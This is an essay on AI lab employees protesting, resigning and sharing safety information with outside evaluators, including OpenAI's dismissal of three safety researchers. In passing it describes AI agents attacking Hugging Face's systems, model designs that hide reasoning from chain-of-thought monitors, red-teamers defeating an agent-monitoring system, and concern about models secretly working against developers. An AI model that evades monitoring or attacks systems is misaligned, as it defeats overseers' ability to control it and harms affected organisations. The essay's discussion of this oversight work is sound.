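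Zarkesh gave Anthropic much credit for delaying its next training run and moving researchers to safety work. He was confident that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cared about the world, but he believed the company had sped up the race and made cooperation harder. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its models predict text, which are normally kept secret, because developers could use such figures to agree on a pace. He admitted that this measure might also suit OpenAI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he complained that Amodei had given the disclosure only one sentence in an essay, and he urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

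Coxon and Zarkesh left the same company within weeks of each other, but Coxon wanted staff at both companies to resist the race, while Zarkesh wanted Anthropic's staff to trust its competitors more. Anthropic could not have satisfied both with a single change of policy.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

The thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024 asked for the freedom to criticise, and did not ask for any particular model to be delayed. They wanted AI developers to accept four principles:

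- Companies would not use contracts or threats to vested equity to stop people from criticising them over risks.
- Staff and former staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

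OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was important and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline. A month earlier, it had dropped its threat to cancel equity. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to run anonymous internal channels, which meets part of the second demand. The companies have conceded much less on the last two demands, and American law rarely provides the rest.

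### The campaign inside Google

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that ban. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He has since argued that the world has become more dangerous, that Google needs to work with democratic governments, and that its basic principle is still that benefits must substantially outweigh harms.

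Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to restore firm limits in 2026. The Pentagon was demanding that AI companies permit "all lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Much of what outsiders know about Turner's campaign comes from his own account, parts of which can't be checked because he chose not to quote private conversations.

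Turner reasoned that Google could withstand losing 100 ordinary engineers but not a handful of stars, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He thought that if he relied on a larger group of senior staff, managers could offer some of them retention bonuses and the rest would lose confidence. In Hirschman's terms, he was looking for the person whose possible exit would most strengthen everyone else's voice.

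About 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which was suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk. The New York Times reported, citing a former official, that these signatures added to the Pentagon's doubts about relying on Google.

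Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body, and took it to Dean over lunch. He then sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner never received their assessment. In April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google to refuse classified work.

Google signed a classified contract that month allowing the government to use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract said the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no veto over the government's lawful operational decisions. Managers described it as a responsible way to support national security. Turner considered the limits unenforceable and resigned. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal.

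Dean stayed. Turner inferred from the weak terms that Dean had never threatened to leave, but he can't know what Dean said in private.

Internal objections sometimes succeeded at Google. In February, before most of Turner's campaign, the company withdrew from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Reviewers can easily recognise a drone swarm as a military project, but they have much less to object to in a contract for all lawful uses, because Google may not know what the model is used for.

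### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026. They called for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow the automation of AI research. A hundred times as many people signed it as had signed "Right to Warn", but they were still a minority of employees, equal in number to only a quarter of Anthropic's staff at the time of its listing.

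A large group is harder to punish than one person. The request was also easy for executives to accept because it did not commit anyone to slowing down on a given date. In September Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models, and Altman and Musk agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train such models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if experiments had become unsafe, the labs should be shut down.

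### Which changes came from protest?

| What changed | Protest that came first | Other likely causes | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google left Project Maven and ruled out AI weapons (2018) | Letter from about 4,000 staff, and resignations | Bad publicity | Strong, but Google later removed the ban |
| OpenAI gave up its threat to cancel equity (2024) | Kokotajlo's refusal to sign | Press publication of the terms | Strong |
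| California protected AI whistleblowers in SB 53 (2025) | "Right to Warn" | Legislators had put similar protection in an earlier bill, SB 1047, before the letter | Moderate |
| Pentagon officials hesitated over Google (March 2026) | Legal brief signed by Google staff | Memories of 2018 | Moderate, and the effect was brief |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training (summer 2026) | "Pacing the Frontier" | Their models had broken into real companies' systems | Weak |
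| Chief executives backed a slowdown (September 2026) | "Pacing the Frontier" and Coxon's resignation | The same break-ins | Moderate |
| Anthropic delayed its next training run (November 2026) | The same letter and several resignations | Unclear; Amodei said no incident had prompted it | Unclear |

Nolan attributes the summer pauses partly to the July letter, but the companies were also investigating incidents that would have given them reason to pause even without the letter. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

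The September statements are harder to explain. Amodei published his proposal within days of Coxon's resignation, while his company's staff were openly agreeing with Coxon. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already backed voluntary slowing and binding rules the weekend before Coxon's posts. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention after Coxon's announcement, which the chief executives' statements increased. Coxon probably made it harder for the chief executives to say nothing, even if some of them already held these views.

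Politicians have also cited employees' protests. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn Congress before it regulated the companies. She also called for a pause in advanced AI development. However, she was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had not resigned.

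The strongest links in the table between employee action and company concessions involve things the companies could give up fairly easily. OpenAI had never used its power to cancel equity, and Google could do without one drone contract in 2018. By 2026 military work was worth more to Google, refusing it could have angered the government, and hundreds of signatures were not enough. An evaluator who protests against a launch is asking the company to give up something valuable, so these successes are a poor guide to her chances.

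### Staying or leaving

Hassabis makes the best-known case for staying. After failing to secure a separate legal structure for DeepMind within Google, he concluded that building trust with Google's leaders was more useful than a charter or a governance board, because it gave him a say when safety questions came up. Turner responds that this influence should have led to at least one binding term in the Pentagon contract. Outsiders can't tell whether Hassabis prevented something worse.

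A second argument for staying is that less careful people would take over. Holden Karnofsky has argued that less careful rivals would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal from the race and find it easier to recruit. Similarly, the evaluator could fear that her replacement would accept the manager's word about a borderline test. This is a good reason for her to stay if she is changing decisions, but a weak one if managers overrule her each time, because her presence then mainly makes their process look sound.

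She can also raise objections repeatedly but resign only once. If staying gave her a 10% chance of improving each of the next four launches, she would have about a one in three chance of improving at least one. But her chance at each launch would fall if her colleagues came to treat her as the official dissenter, and it might be far below 10% to begin with.

Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that resigning and protesting in public both work better than people expect. He thinks that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that executives fear losing staff who decide they are working for "the bad guys". He cites a federal bill that Anthropic had privately circulated, under which only the US commerce secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model.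 After fierce criticism online, Amodei admitted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin did not think the promised changes went far enough and asked Anthropic's staff to keep up the pressure. Criticism did move the company in this case, but most of the visible criticism came from outside it.

People who leave often want to speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Hubinger and Marks have shown that senior staff can sometimes speak bluntly without resigning. A junior evaluator could not assume the same tolerance, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn.

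Leaving may also improve a person's judgement. Zarkesh had been questioning Anthropic's effect on the world before he left, but he saw how motivated his own reasoning was only after months of talking to people elsewhere. His biases had been hard to notice among intelligent, well-meaning colleagues who shared them. Former employees have biases too, and someone who has given up a job over a belief has a reason to keep believing it.

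The decisive issue for Turner was complicity. He thought that someone who had pledged not to support autonomous weapons could not keep building AI for a military that wanted them, even if the contract did not make clear how the military would use the model. An employee who stays could reply that her own work is harmless, or that she prevents more harm than she contributes to. Turner asked only that those who had signed the pledge explain in public how staying was consistent with it, say that they no longer held it, or quit.

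Hirschman noticed that the argument for staying to prevent the worst gets stronger as an organisation gets worse, especially when its failures would also hurt the people who leave, as an AI catastrophe would. An evaluator who relies on that argument may therefore never conclude that she should leave. She could decide in advance what would make her resign, such as a launch without a required test, and tell someone outside her team who can remind her if it happens.

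## When may safety staff share what they know with outside researchers?

Safety staff can safely share information with an outside researcher only when their company has approved the person, the subject and the means of communication. American law mostly protects reports to officials and superiors, so an employee who tells a researcher too much can lose her job. She may not know what counts as too much, even if her work includes talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and they said they had been doing what the company asked.

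### What the three researchers did

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the open letter they published on 8 October. Korbak was the technical contact for the non-profit evaluator METR when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni also worked on the investigation and tested whether models' aims matched their developers' intentions. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" letter made popular.

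All three wanted developers to keep their models' reasoning readable. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, which people can read to see whether it is planning to cheat or do harm. Some newer designs let a model do more of this work internally, as numbers never turned into words. Such a model might be more capable, but its monitors would have less to read.

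The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation from late October, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

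Greenblatt also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, because METR had hired him to help read the agents' logs. OpenAI's managers and some of its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Amelia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through the company's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

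OpenAI's staff were therefore dealing with a man who was both an investigator with some access to company records and a campaigner on model design. Permission to discuss the agents' logs with him would not have covered the design of the next model, but the two subjects could easily come up in the same conversation.

### From the leak to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about an industry race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating a leak.

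In late September OpenAI's security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team said it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The team found that some of the researchers had set messages in those chats to disappear. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and fired them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

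The researchers addressed their 8 October letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

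The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Neither disputes that Korbak and Balesni were in contact with Greenblatt, that some of this contact was on Signal, or that Wang had access to an executive's email. They disagree on these points:

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak to The Information | It suspected the three of passing on model designs, but has given a broader reason for dismissing them | None of them was the source, and they don't know who was | Who the source was |
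| Contact with outside researchers | They mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures | They acted within their jobs and shared no confidential information | What they sent, including messages that have since disappeared |
| Use of Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Whether OpenAI tolerated Signal among other staff |
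| The executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang had asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported this within minutes | What she opened, and what OpenAI objected to |
| The rules | The policies were clear | Policies for the investigation were still being written, and Balesni kept his managers informed | The policies and any approvals |
| The motive | A breach of trust, not the raising of safety concerns | Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests | What the people who made the decision were thinking |

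### Weighing the two accounts

A company that owns valuable designs can't let each employee decide which details are harmless to share, because details that are harmless on their own may together reveal the secret. It also has reason to care how employees communicate, because if an employee's messages to a suspected leaker have vanished, an investigator can't tell whether she leaked anything. OpenAI had another reason to worry, since Free Press Journal reports that weeks earlier police had arrested a man accused of bugging its meetings.

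OpenAI has also alleged misconduct beyond what the letter describes. Zvi, the blogger quoted in earlier sections, relays its claim that the researchers did more than share information with an outside organisation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company's phrase "pattern of misconduct". Employers often have legal reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and a duty to respect former staff's privacy. OpenAI's statements might therefore be just as short if it had found something serious.

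Employees cannot answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The three fired researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they were accused of mishandling. They had also heard rumours that someone had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised this with them. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

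Their strongest argument is about notice. They say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was making its policies as it went along. A person in Korbak's position would have relied on past practice and on what his managers appeared to accept. If the company then found this inadequate, it could have warned him and set a new rule. Immediate dismissal is easier to defend if he broke a written rule or deceived somebody, and outsiders don't know whether he did either.

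The public facts don't establish the motive. All three had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development, and two had led the campaign against a design that OpenAI was reported to be using, which is consistent with a pretext. But OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later, after METR had hired Greenblatt, so the company clearly hadn't decided to stop dealing with either. Balesni was unsure, and wrote that part of him hoped the cause was only a badly run investigation, "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a rollercoaster summer".

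Whatever the motive, colleagues may have become more cautious. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but it fits what Milliken and colleagues heard from employees who had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. Employees who don't know which act led to the three losing their jobs can't be sure of not repeating it unless they avoid outsiders altogether.

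According to Zvi, a research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Agreeing committed OpenAI to little new, because it had already promised or publicly supported most of what the letter recommended. The request for clear rules on outside contact is a better test of the company's agreement, since staff can see whether it has written them.

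None of the three appears to have sued over the dismissals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the attack on Hugging Face. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he alleges the company's culture puts growth ahead of safety, and that OpenAI replied that he has singled it out for a problem every major developer shares. A court may therefore examine how OpenAI handled safety that summer without deciding whether it treated these employees fairly.

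An independent reviewer could settle most of the factual questions by comparing the written policies, the managers' approvals and the surviving messages, without publishing any designs. The board committee the researchers wrote to would be an obvious body to arrange this.

### The Aschenbrenner case

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really dismissed for warning the board about the company's security. OpenAI denied that the warning was the reason.

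Zvi points out that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for. Aschenbrenner could therefore describe the document in public, and people could argue about whether it was sensitive. Zvi thinks this made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company may have concluded that it is safer to explain less when it fires someone. That would be sensible for its lawyers but bad for staff who want to know the rules.

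The similarity between the two cases is suggestive, but they are not enough to establish that OpenAI uses confidentiality to remove critics. Sharing edited documents with outside researchers had already ended one employee's career at OpenAI more than two years before Balesni did it, yet the researchers still had to ask for clear instructions in their letter.

### Why model designs are the hardest secret to share

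Suppose the evaluator from the earlier sections notices that a new model writes out much less of its reasoning than the last one. An outside evaluator who sees only the model's answers might conclude that it solves problems in fewer steps. If the new design has instead moved the reasoning out of sight, the company's monitors are weaker than they appear, and the outsider needs to know about the design to realise this.

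The same fact could be very valuable to a competitor. A rival that learns which technique worked can skip the experiments that failed, and the company can't take the information back. A leak could also make AI more dangerous by encouraging other developers to adopt a design that nobody can monitor. Korbak and colleagues make this point in their own defence, saying that the article in The Information undermined their attempts to get companies to limit such designs.

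Sharing secrets with an outside organisation creates another place they could be stolen from. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

A common compromise is to let an outsider examine confidential information and publish only a conclusion. This works for company accounts because auditors check them against detailed standards that other accountants understand. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI safety is not ready for this arrangement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the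 test. Until the field has shared standards, she argues, other researchers need to see the evidence and debate it rather than rely on a trusted evaluator's opinion.

If, as Cotra argues, the wider field needs the evidence and not only an evaluator's conclusion, letting staff confide in one approved organisation is not enough. Somebody also has to decide which parts of the evidence can be shared outside the company, and the company will usually want to make that decision itself.

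### Anthropic's agreement with METR

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes earlier, informal trials in which developers gave METR, an evaluator, some non-public access and free computing power. It argues for formal agreements.

Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR on 15 October, two weeks after OpenAI's dismissals. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or internal design.

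This is much clearer than the situation Korbak described, because an Anthropic employee knows whom she may talk to and has a familiar standard for deciding what to tell them. The company is also encouraging these conversations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But if she had the same worry as Balesni, about a design that hides a model's reasoning, she could not explain the design to METR. Anthropic excludes architecture, the subject of the OpenAI dispute, because it considers the risk of leaks high.

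METR is so far the only organisation with this much access. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, evaluators carry out narrow studies and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing part of a risk report on those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. An employee would therefore need to check an evaluator's tier before assuming she could speak as freely as she does to METR.

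Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this weakens their independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners usually publish less than METR does, but they work for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

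The announcement gave Anthropic no veto over METR's findings. The company could require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR could publicly dispute them as long as it did not reveal what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic, even without a veto, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, which seems broader than the categories it had announced. The two organizations may have negotiated separate terms for it.

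Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because the assessment was about how fast AI was accelerating AI research, and a detailed answer might help rivals accelerate their own. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

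### OpenAI's pilot and contracts

On 22 October OpenAI disclosed a smaller experiment, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reports that they found new weaknesses. It also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times. Some secrecy is easy to justify, because a full description of a weakness would show attackers, or a model that read it, how to avoid being caught.

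On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the work, which includes source code, training data, unfinished versions of models, and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible. Source code can reveal a good deal about a model's design, so OpenAI may sometimes show evaluators more than Anthropic does.

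Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. It is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge.

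Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken or repeating gossip. It also means that an employee's account is not enough on its own, even when she is the only person willing to give it.

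Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the agreements fell short of Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI said the agreements met its obligations under the White House Accord and were a first phase, so it may still intend to go further.

### What the rules settle for an employee

Suppose the evaluator wants to tell an outsider about the missing biological weapons test. At Anthropic, she could tell one of METR's six embedded staff, much as she would tell a colleague in risk assessment. The test involves no customer data, legal advice or model architecture, so her manager would have little basis for calling this a leak.

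At OpenAI, she would first have to find out whether the skipped weapons test was within an evaluator's assignment. Apollo is studying whether models act against their developers, so the test might be outside its assignment. If Apollo took up the matter, it would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. Asking could expose her, because so few people know about the test.

She would also have to choose how to communicate. The company's own chat system would leave a record that she had permission, but managers may be able to read it. A private app would give her more privacy but, as Korbak and Balesni discovered, using one may later count against her. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would solve this problem if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

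Even under good rules, employees still have to make some judgements about what to share. Suppose an employee knows that a new model writes out less of its reasoning because it feeds its internal calculations back into itself. Any tester could observe the change in behaviour, but the reason for it is a detail of the model's architecture. She will find it hard to explain why the change matters without hinting at the reason. She could ask the company to approve her wording in advance, but the person who approves it might be the manager who wants to launch the model.

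Approval can also go out of date. Greenblatt moved from Redwood to METR within months, and an employee who had permission to talk to him at Redwood would need to check whether it still applied at METR. Permission to share information with METR's embedded team presumably does not cover everyone at METR. A written note naming the person, subject, channel and end date would protect an employee far better than a general understanding that the company encourages collaboration.

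The published terms mostly cover what evaluators may see and publish, and give little detail on how a company will treat an employee it accuses of telling them too much. Developers could fill this gap by promising accused employees a written accusation, a chance to reply and a decision by someone other than the managers whose work the evaluators are checking. Without such a promise, embedded evaluators may learn less from staff than one would expect from their access. Wang said after her dismissal that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on.
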